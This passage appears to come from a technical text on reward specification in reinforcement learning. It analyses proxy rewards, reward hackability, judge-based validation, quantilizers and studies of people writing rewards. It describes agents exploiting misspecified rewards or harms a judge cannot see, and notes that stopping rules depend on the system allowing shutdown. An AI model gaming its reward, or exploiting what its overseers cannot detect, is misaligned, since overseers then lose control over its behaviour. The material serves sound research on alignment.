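The theorem depends on what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the human validator assumption, that a person who observes a simulated trace can tell whether it is acceptable. If the judge notices a violation only with probability d, the test bounds the probability of a noticed violation, d·v, so the guarantee for the violation probability v weakens from δ to δ/d. For example, 300 traces can certify a bound of 1% if the judge notices every violation, but only 2% if the judge misses half of them.

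If the judge can't detect a harm, such as the earlier chatbot's effect on its users' intelligence, d is 0 and no number of traces helps. The authors compare this case with the theory that lead in Roman dishes slowly made the empire's rulers less intelligent. They don't determine when the assumption holds, and they expect that designers can probably establish it only in narrow applications.

A penalty based on the same judge's verdicts does not protect against harms the judge misses. A policy with a hidden harm has a penalised return of J(π) − c·0, so if the harm raises the task return even slightly, that policy beats the harmless one for every value of c. Raising c makes matters worse if the harmless policy occasionally commits a violation that the judge does see. Suppose it earns 10 with a visible violation probability of 0.01, while the policy with the hidden harm earns only 5. The agent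 then prefers the harmful policy once c exceeds 500.

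## Rewards built from a limited set of state attributes

The simplest reward on state attributes is a weighted sum, like the one for the self-driving car. If φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s) are the attributes of state s, the agent receives

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

when it reaches s. The return of a trace is then

G(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + … + w_kΦ_k(τ),

where the attribute total Φᵢ(τ) is the sum of φᵢ over the states the agent reaches, discounted if the rewards are. Two traces with the same totals have the same return, whatever weights the designer picks.

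Suppose a hospital cart drives down an empty corridor and then past a row of waiting patients. On each stretch, it can drive at speed 1 or 3. Closeness to people is 0 in the corridor and 1 beside the patients. The designer wants the cart to drive at speed 3 in the corridor and speed 1 beside the patients. Driving slowly all the way takes too long.

| Corridor | Beside patients | Verdict | Speed total | Closeness total |
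|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | unacceptable | 2 | 1 |
| fast | slow | acceptable | 4 | 1 |
| slow | fast | unacceptable | 4 | 1 |
| fast | fast | unacceptable | 6 | 1 |

The two traces in the middle have equal totals, so every weighted sum gives them the same return. The acceptable trace can't be the only one with the highest return, because driving fast throughout earns more if the weight on speed is positive, and driving slowly throughout earns more if it is negative. Discounting breaks the tie between the two middle traces but doesn't change this, since the acceptable trace's speed total, 3 + γ, still lies between 1 + γ and 3 + 3γ.

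Adding a third attribute, speed times closeness, solves the problem. If the reward is speed minus twice this product, the acceptable trace earns 2 and the others earn 0, −2 and 0. Weights that change between steps would also work, because the designer could reward speed in the corridor and penalize it beside the patients. Neither remedy would have helped with the fleet of empty cars, because no attribute there contained information about passengers.

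The corner test for visit counts extends to attribute totals. A policy's expected totals are weighted sums of its expected visit counts, so the totals of all policies also form a polytope, with one coordinate per attribute. Choosing the weights means choosing a direction in this smaller space, and the earlier proof applies unchanged:

**Some fixed weights give an only-good solution exactly when the polytope of attribute totals has a corner that only policies with acceptable traces can reach.**

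This test is harder to pass than the one on visit counts, because policies at different corners of the old polytope may now map to the same point, and some old corners end up inside the new one. With a single attribute, the polytope is a line segment with at most two corners, so the designer can only choose between maximizing the attribute and minimizing it.

### When the reward omits something people value

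Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a person values L attributes but the reward names only J of them. Their model describes the world by a list of L numbers and makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound as well.
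- The robot's objective, called the proxy, is continuous and rises with each of the J named attributes.
- The robot changes the world continuously, and over unlimited time the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The route is otherwise arbitrary.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and allocating the freed resources to a named one.

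The second theorem gives a condition under which maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that for every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. The proof considers a state with the highest proxy value attainable with utility at least u. From that state, the robot can still trade some of an omitted attribute for more of a named one, so maximizing the proxy eventually takes it to states with utility below u. If the condition fails, the result does not hold for some proxy and some route.

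Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a two-attribute example that makes the role of the lower bound clear. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Now suppose the proxy is x alone:

| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final y | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
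| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32, but beauty can fall all the way to its lower bound. If that bound is 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, maximizing the proxy raises utility. Neth therefore objects that the theorem shows only that optimizing a proxy would make things worse than they were if the bounds were low enough. He also points out that the condition excludes any utility with a minimum, although proxies can do harm in those cases too.

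He proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. If the condition holds and the world settles into a final state, the first theorem implies that this final state is worse than the start. With a lower bound of 0, the starting point (3, 3) satisfies the condition because its utility of 6 is above 4.25, but the starting point (2, 2) does not satisfy it.

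Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the reward. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Maximizing the sum of the two included attributes gives about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a utility of about 14.1. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because a diversity of −3 uses as many resources as a diversity of 3. The omitted attributes therefore stop at 0 and utility can't fall without limit, but the basic trade-off is the same.

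### What changes with a fixed horizon

These theorems apply only in the limit as time goes to infinity, so they imply nothing about the state of the world at step H. A robot that did nothing until step H and then started optimizing would satisfy all their assumptions.

A more useful test assumes that the agent maximizes a named attribute within the horizon. Suppose a hospital has ten robots, one making deliveries and nine cleaning. At each step, a scheduler may move one robot from one task to the other. Utility is √x + √y, where x robots deliver and y clean, but the scheduler's reward at each step is the increase in x. Its return is the total increase, so it moves a robot to deliveries whenever that is necessary to maximize the final x.

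| Horizon | Delivering | Cleaning | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 9 or more | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the designer accepts runs that end with a utility of at least 4, this reward is an only-good solution for every horizon up to 8, but for horizons of 9 or more, every optimal run is unacceptable. Whether leaving cleaning out of the reward does harm depends on how many trades the agent has time to make.

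The claim that utility becomes arbitrarily low does not hold for a finite process, because such a process has a worst state. The first theorem holds for a finite process only if the agent can complete the relevant trades in time.

### Remedies for an incomplete reward

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep the robot from changing any omitted attribute. If the proxy equals the person's utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

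Another remedy is to change the proxy as the robot works. This isn't enough by itself, because a badly behaved robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for named ones. The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

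(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. With U concave, C convex and both smooth, a small enough gain in the proxy also raises utility.

In Neth's example, the state (4, 2) uses all the resources and has a utility of 6. Beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness there, so the person should name beauty. The robot trades happiness for beauty, and utility rises until the two are equal at 3.32. Utility then starts to fall unless the person changes the proxy or stops the robot.

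Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the person repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant, the world converges to the best feasible state.

Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, when people usually use proxies because they can't. He suggests the less demanding rule of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. For the ten robots, this would end the run after step 5, the first that lowers utility. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it works only if someone notices the decline and the system allows itself to be switched off.

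### Rewards that never mislead

If training might stop early, every change that raises the written reward's expected return should ideally be at least harmless by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues make this demand precise. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a reward that gives all policies the same expected return is unhackable with any other. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial.

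Their main theorem is that over a broad set of policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the set identically. A set is broad if it contains an open region, that is, some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of visit counts. Under each reward, policies with the same expected return lie on one plane in the space of visit counts, and the planes for different returns are parallel. If the planes of one reward cross those of the other, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The planes must therefore coincide, and both returns must increase in the same direction.

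Restricting the set of all stationary policies to good ones doesn't avoid the theorem, because the policies within any positive ε of the optimum also contain an open region. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies.

A finite set of policies has no open region. If at least two of its policies have different visit counts, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it. The designer can find one by gradually changing the original reward until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and no comparison has been reversed. Because there are finitely many policies, the designer can choose changes that don't make them all tie at once.

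For example, a cleaning robot decides separately whether to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of written and true rewards is unhackable over the eight deterministic policies. A policy with a higher written reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so its true reward is never lower. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the written reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way.

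The protection in the first case is lost when policies can randomize. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The first policy scores higher under the written reward (0.5 versus 0.4), but the second scores higher under the true reward (1.4 versus 0.5).

The only-good demand is much weaker. Rewards A and C in the first cart example are both only-good solutions, but they form a hackable pair:

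| Policy | Expected return under A | Expected return under C |
|---|---|---|
| around, slow | 4 | 6 |
| around, fast | 1 | 3.6 |
| through, slow | 3 | 1 |
| through, fast | 0 | −1.4 |

The rewards disagree about the two policies in the middle, but an agent that maximizes either reward perfectly chooses neither of them.

An unhackable reward can also fail to be an only-good solution, because unhackability allows ties between policies. If the designer of the cleaning robot accepts only runs that clean all three rooms, a reward for cleaning just the attic and bedroom makes skipping the kitchen optimal too.

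Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. For example, a dishwashing agent could in principle solve climate change. That policy would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well by human values, but this mismatch doesn't make the reward dangerous. They also emphasize that a hackable reward doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

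### Nearly correct rewards

A reward can name every attribute and still fail if it gets their relative importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove this and two related results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume developers can guarantee that an agent's values are close to human values in some specified sense, and ask whether this rules out a catastrophic agent. An agent's values are η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at or below η as the agent optimizes ever harder, whatever optimization method it uses. They are fully catastrophic if η is the lowest possible human value.

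The answer depends on what the developers can guarantee:

| Guarantee | When a catastrophic agent can still pass |
|---|---|
| In a finite world, the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. | If humans consider no state perfect, a fully catastrophic agent can pass whenever β allows even one wrong state. |
| In a continuous world, the two differ by more than α with probability below β. | A fully catastrophic agent can always pass, however small α and β are. |
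| The agent values all the attributes that humans value, but may trade them off differently. | An η-catastrophic agent can pass exactly when some efficient state has human value η or less. |

The last two rows assume bounded sets of states or attribute values. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the finite case with an agent that controls two railway switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. An agent could agree with them about the first three but assign 1 to the crash. In a world with a million states, agreement on 999,999 would be just as inadequate. The guarantee can be looser if humans consider some states perfect, because the agent must then also be wrong about all of those. The continuous case is similar, with a thin spike of high value at the worst state.

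Neth's two attributes illustrate the third result. The reward 20x + y includes both happiness and beauty, but with lower bounds of 0 its maximum is at (4.25, 0), the same point that maximizes x alone. At that point, a small amount of happiness takes 19 times as many resources as the same amount of beauty but adds 20 times as much to the reward. The outcome isn't fully catastrophic, because the state (0, 0) is worse.

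These theorems show that catastrophic rewards can meet demanding conditions, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such rewards. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural and say that estimating its probability would require assumptions about how training selects values.

### Rewards based on mistaken beliefs about the agent

A designer may leave out an attribute because they wrongly believe it will never matter. Someone who thinks that a robot can't climb onto the table won't write a penalty for doing so. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, therefore distinguish the designer's model of the agent and its environment from the agent's more accurate model. The two models have the same states but may differ in available actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

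The designer also has a set of expectations, each limiting how often the agent should visit certain states, measured by discounted frequency. "Never enter the waiting room" requires a frequency of 0, and "visit the ward" requires a frequency above 0. The designer considers a reward sufficient if all the policies they think the agent might choose meet every expectation in the designer's model. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model violates an expectation in that model. Avoiding misspecification resembles the only-good demand, but the requirements are on visit frequencies instead of traces.

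Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that sometimes no reward is both sufficient in the designer's model and correct in the agent's. In their example, one button leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, but the designer has confused the two. A reward that makes the safe button optimal in one model makes the unsafe button optimal in the other. The example works only if rewards depend on just the current state and action, and the agent takes no action in the final state. If the reward may also depend on the next state, a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state makes the safe button optimal in both models. A designer who is unsure how the agent works can therefore avoid some mistakes by rewarding outcomes instead of actions.

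The algorithm is meant to recover the designer's expectations from the reward. It handles states that the agent must avoid and states that it must visit. It assumes that the designer expects an optimal policy and that the designer's model is known.

1. For each state, a linear program looks for a policy that is optimal in the designer's model and visits that state. If there is none, the state might be forbidden.
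2. A second program looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the state might be a goal.
3. A third program searches the agent's model for a policy that avoids all possible forbidden states and visits all possible goals. It can make exceptions, but at a cost.
4. If the policy needs no exceptions, the agent uses it. Otherwise, the algorithm asks the designer about the states involved, turns confirmed expectations into strict constraints, drops the others and repeats step 3.

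For example, suppose the designer thinks the door to the waiting room is locked and rewards the cart for reaching the ward. No optimal policy in the designer's model enters the waiting room, so the algorithm treats it as possibly forbidden. If the door is really open, the cart still goes around without asking. If the other route turns out to be blocked, the algorithm asks whether the cart has to avoid the waiting room.

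The third program contains an error as printed. Its constraint for a goal requires the visit frequency plus a non-negative allowance to be at least 0, so it always holds. The right-hand side should be a small positive number. Even with this correction, a positive visit frequency means only that the agent sometimes reaches the goal. The constraint for forbidden states is stronger, because a frequency of 0 means the agent avoids them with probability 1.

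They tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with a program answering the queries correctly. The comparison method was a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The simplified version gave possible goals a high reward and possible forbidden states a negative one, and then maximized the total without asking questions. These are the average results for the largest grid of each kind:

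| Grid world | Size | Queries | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.50 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm's queries covered only a small fraction of the states. Another query-based method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan report no violations for their own algorithm because they consider compliance guaranteed, but that guarantee depends on correct answers and an accurate account of the designer's beliefs. The comparison method also ran in under a second, excluding the time needed to find the possible goals and forbidden states.

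### Limiting optimization when a cost is unknown

If the designer can't identify what the reward omits, another option is to optimize the reward less strongly. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Taylor proposed earlier. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as what people usually do, and samples from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by reward. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, so the average of any non-negative measure of harm, even one the designer doesn't know, is also at most 1/q times as high.

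Suppose porters choose among three routes, and the reward measures only speed:

| Route | Porters' choice | Reward | Choice with q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| service lift | 40% | 5 | 80% |
| waiting room | 10% | 10 | 20% |

The designer doesn't know where the unmeasured harm occurs but assumes that it averages at most 1 per trip when porters choose the route. In the worst case, all of it occurs in the waiting room, and each trip through there would cause 10.

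| Rule | Average reward | Worst average cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy the porters | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| quantilizer with q = ½ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| maximize the reward | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Quantilal control extends this idea to Markov decision processes. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let σ be the reference policy. The unknown cost attaches to states and averages at most 1 under σ. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, which means maximizing

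average reward under π − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where the maximum is over the states that π visits and η sets the importance of the unknown cost. The ratio appears because the worst possible cost is concentrated in the state whose visits have increased by the largest factor. If π visits a state that σ never does, the ratio is infinite, so the agent avoids all such states.

Some Markov policy always achieves the best value, and under ordinary discounting some stationary policy does too, although it may have to randomize. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time under ordinary discounting. The method is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, but the designer needs to know how often the reference policy visits each state.

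The cost attaches to states, so a designer who wants only acceptable traces needs the final state to record whether the trace was acceptable. If the largest ratio is m, the agent is at most m times as likely as the reference policy to produce an unacceptable trace. For example, if porters produce an unacceptable trace 1% of the time and m is 2, the agent does so at most 2% of the time. The bound is 0 only if the porters never produce an unacceptable trace.

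## Experiments and studies of people who write rewards

Abel and colleagues estimated how often a Markov reward can express a task by generating random sets of acceptable policies (SOAPs) and running their linear program on each one. Each point in their plots is the share of 200 random SOAPs for which a suitable reward exists. By default, the environment has four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each SOAP contains two policies.

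They varied six properties one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differ. To vary the last property, they started from a reference policy and tossed a weighted coin in each state to decide whether the next policy should switch to a randomly chosen action.

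In nearly every setting, some SOAPs had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the designer accepted more policies, and fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became less alike. More SOAPs had a suitable reward in the "range" sense, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, than in the "equal" sense, which requires them to have equal value. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

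### What random tasks can show

Differences between the policies matter so much because, when the designer accepts exactly two policies, a suitable reward can exist only if they differ in exactly one state. If they differ in more, then by the argument from the exclusive-or task, both would have to be optimal in every state. Any mixture of the two would then also be optimal, and the designer doesn't accept the mixtures. With four states and three actions, each policy has 80 possible partners, and only 8 of them differ from it in exactly one state, so at most 10% of random pairs are expressible, in either sense. With six states, the limit is 12 in 728, or 1.6%.

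Designers usually start from a rule, such as a list of the admissible actions in each state, rather than choosing acceptable policies at random. If every policy visits every state, a reward of 0 for admissible actions and −1 for the rest expresses any such list. With four states and three actions there are 7⁴ = 2,401 of these lists, but about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible SOAPs, so a random draw would almost never produce one. Random draws can therefore overstate how often designers' tasks fail. They can also understate it, since "always move in the same direction" is a simple rule that no Markov reward expresses. The experiment shows that failures aren't confined to hand-built examples, but designers can't use it to estimate how likely a real task is to fail.

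It also tests a stronger demand than the only-good one. The earlier penalty for deviating from a single acceptable policy would meet the only-good demand for each of these SOAPs.

Abel and colleagues' second experiment used the textbook grid world with a goal and a fire. The agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The designer accepts two extremely cautious policies. In the cells next to the fire, they choose a safe action and wait for a slip to carry the agent onwards. Abel and colleagues computed a reward from these policies and compared it with the usual one, which gives 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward for 250 episodes of 10 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. After each episode, they measured how closely the agent's policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones in the states it would visit.

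With the computed reward, the agent soon matched one of the two policies that defined the score. With the usual reward, it levelled off slightly below a full match. The comparison favoured the computed reward, which was built from those same two policies. Abel and colleagues say that neither reward's policies are necessarily better. The score also measures only how closely the agent matches a policy, not how often it ends up in the fire.

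### Trial and error

Designers rarely begin with a list of acceptable policies. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked people who had published on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards. Eight described their process, which was much the same in each case. They wrote down a weighted sum of attributes, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or attributes by hand until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. Of the ten papers reviewed in detail, only one fully specified its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, all of which can affect which policy is optimal.

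For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues collected rewards that reinforcement-learning practitioners had written for a small simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. They found that even experts made two kinds of error. The first is overfitting, where a designer keeps adjusting a reward until one agent behaves well and may end up with what *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes as a reward over-engineered for that algorithm or that configuration of the environment. The second is an invalid task specification, meaning that the reward describes the wrong task. Designers often make this error by scoring each state by how good it looks in isolation.

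In the task, an agent lives on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The designer wants the agent to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

Suppose someone gives a reward of 0.8 for not being thirsty and 0.2 for not being hungry. The four combinations then get 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which looks like a sensible ranking of how well the agent is doing. An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step is thirsty 10% of the time and always hungry, so it averages 0.72 per step. If the food is three cells away, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty, walks back to drink and then returns to the food averages only about 0.68, because it is thirsty more than a quarter of the time. Over a long run, the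 agent that never eats gets more reward, even though the other is free of hunger on about half its steps. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and nothing for thirst would have been correct, but it seems to ignore half the problem.

### Scoring a reward by its ranking of traces

Training an agent to find out whether a reward works is slow and invites overfitting. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, proposes a check that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of traces, or pairs of probability distributions over traces, and the designer counts how often the reward's expected returns agree:

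σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The count excludes any pairs the person leaves uncompared.

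In the paper's example, a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0), crash (−50), or take a gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather park. The reward matches people's preferences in the other five comparisons, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged for runs that never end, provided the options in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient either. With a fixed horizon, shaping leaves it unchanged only if the final potentials meet the condition described earlier.

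A high coefficient is evidence about how a reward ranks traces, however, and the hospital cart shows that a reward can rank traces well and still have an optimal policy that produces unacceptable ones. The cart's designer accepts two traces and rejects four, which gives eight comparisons between an accepted trace and a rejected one. Reward A ranked some traces badly but was an only-good solution. Reward B ranked every accepted trace above every rejected one, but it led the cart to drive fast and spill one load in ten.

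| Reward | Agree | Disagree | Tied by the reward | σ | Violation probability when optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The coefficient is higher for B, the reward that leads the cart to spill, than for A. It can account for risk if the designer also compares distributions, for example by ranking "around, then slow" above "around, then fast". Only A ranks these two correctly, but adding the comparison only lowers B's score to 0.78 and raises A's to 0.71, because one comparison out of nine has little effect on the score, even when it determines what the cart does.

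In a small process, the designer can check the optimal policies directly. Backward induction finds every action that is optimal under the reward. If the state records everything the verdict depends on, a second backward pass, restricted to those actions, finds the highest probability of a violation under any optimal policy. The reward is an only-good solution exactly when that probability is 0.

### Eleven practitioners choose between rewards

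Muslimani and colleagues studied 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with research experience in the field, to test whether the coefficient helps people. The task was a version of Hungry-Thirsty. Participants read the rules, took a quiz, played the game and studied a ranking of 12 traces with videos. They then chose between two rewards at a time, over four rounds. The rewards were ones that Booth and colleagues had collected, or rescaled versions of them.

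Every participant worked under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the two rewards. In the second, they also saw each reward's coefficient, and the third added a plot of the two rankings. To decide which reward in a pair was better, the researchers trained agents on both with three standard algorithms, using a range of settings and ten random seeds, and compared how long the agents avoided hunger.

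| Measure | Reward only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of better rewards chosen | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The differences in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Without the coefficient, just over half the participants did no better than chance, though three made no mistakes. Most participants liked the plot best. Two liked the bare coefficient least because it hid too much detail.

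These results are encouraging for a tool that compares rewards, but the set-up favoured it. The researchers generated the ranking of 12 traces from the number of steps without hunger, instead of asking a person to rank them, and judged the trained agents by the same measure. The coefficient therefore gave participants a summary of the measure they were trying to satisfy, without the mistakes a human expert would make. Participants also didn't have to write a reward, and the better of two rewards may still be a bad one. The times exclude the work of ranking the traces, though that may be manageable, since in this task scores from 12 traces correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), moves from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

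### Ranking policies instead of pairs of traces

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparison is too coarse to tell an excellent reward from a mediocre one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, starts from pairs of traces in which a person prefers one to the other. It assumes that all the preferred traces come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward.

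1. Estimate from the preferred traces how much the expert would value each action, that is, the expected return of taking it once and then acting like the expert.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected traces.
3. Produce a series of policies, each of which shifts some probability towards the actions the expert values. The new probability of an action is proportional to the old one times e^(Q/α), where Q is the expert's value for the action and α controls the size of the shift.
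4. Rank these policies by their expected return under the reward being tested, and compute the rank correlation with the order in which step 3 produced them.

They tested both coefficients on a simulated running robot and on a grid task in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. They built five rewards for each task, ranging from the true one down to an uninformative one. The middle ones added a bonus for an irrelevant second goal.

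| Reward | Pairwise, grid | Policy-based, grid | Pairwise, robot | Policy-based, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| true reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| small bonus for second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| large bonus for second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The pairwise coefficient gives four of the five rewards a perfect score, partly because every comparison paired a run by a fully trained agent with a run by a half-trained one. Any reward that ranks the better agent higher gets a 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of traces, and a full ranking of 12 traces contains 66 comparisons, not all of them easy. A fairer test would have applied the pairwise coefficient to the same series of policies.

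The new coefficient also depends on Wang and colleagues' proposition that each policy in the series is better than the one before, from every state. The proposition is false as stated. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 immediately or enter a room where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing. It enters half the time but then picks the right action only 1% of the time, so its expected return is 2.55. The expert would always enter, so step 3 makes the agent enter more often. With α = 10, it enters 62% of the time but picks the right action only 2.7% of the time, and its expected return falls to about 2.05. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that the order was nearly right in the two test tasks, but a designer can't assume that it will be in others.

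Wang and colleagues call the coefficient "more of a necessity indicator" because a high score certifies a reward only within the region that the given traces cover. Optimizing the reward can produce traces outside that region.

### Goals and rewards from people without AI training

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people do better when they state a goal than when they write a reward. Some works, including Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment*, assume that they do. The study had 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken a course on AI.

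Half of the participants watched videos of a robot and tried to write a specification that would produce the same behaviour. In one video, a robot picked up a suitcase and put it down somewhere else. The other tasks involved stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each participant specified every task twice, once by ticking the facts that should hold at the end and once by filling in a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions. All the tasks were deterministic and had only six or seven facts.

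A specification counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it. This is weaker than requiring that only acceptable traces be optimal. Even a reward table of zeros counts as correct, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Rani and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether a correct specification was "underspecified", meaning that it allowed other optimal traces. With 15 people and three tasks, there were 45 specifications of each kind.

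| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| correct, no other optimal trace | 8 | 17 |
| correct but underspecified | 0 | 4 |
| incorrect | 37 | 24 |

Rewards worked better than goals. In the goal version, people often ticked facts that were true only in the middle of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", which made the goal impossible to reach. They were describing what the robot did, and a table of scores can represent that more easily.

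In a first follow-up with five people, new videos showed when facts stopped being true, and 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In a second, 15 people specified only the suitcase task and scored facts without reference to actions. Ten goals and ten rewards were correct. The share of correct rewards was higher without actions (67%) than with them in the main study (47%), though the main study also included two other tasks. These results don't support the conclusion Rani and colleagues draw from the second follow-up, that actions had made rewards easier to write.

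Participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and they rated it as more work. In the other half of the study, 15 people saw a specification and chose which of three videos showed the behavior it would produce. They were right 42 times out of 45 for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards. Recognizing what a small reward does seems much easier than writing one, although guessing would have given 15 correct answers on average.

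If only the behaviour in the video is acceptable, 17 of the 45 rewards (38%) in the main study were only-good solutions, and the tasks were small and deterministic. A demonstration can hide the mistake in the four underspecified rewards, because an agent that happens to break ties the right way will look perfect.

### From objectives to attributes to weights

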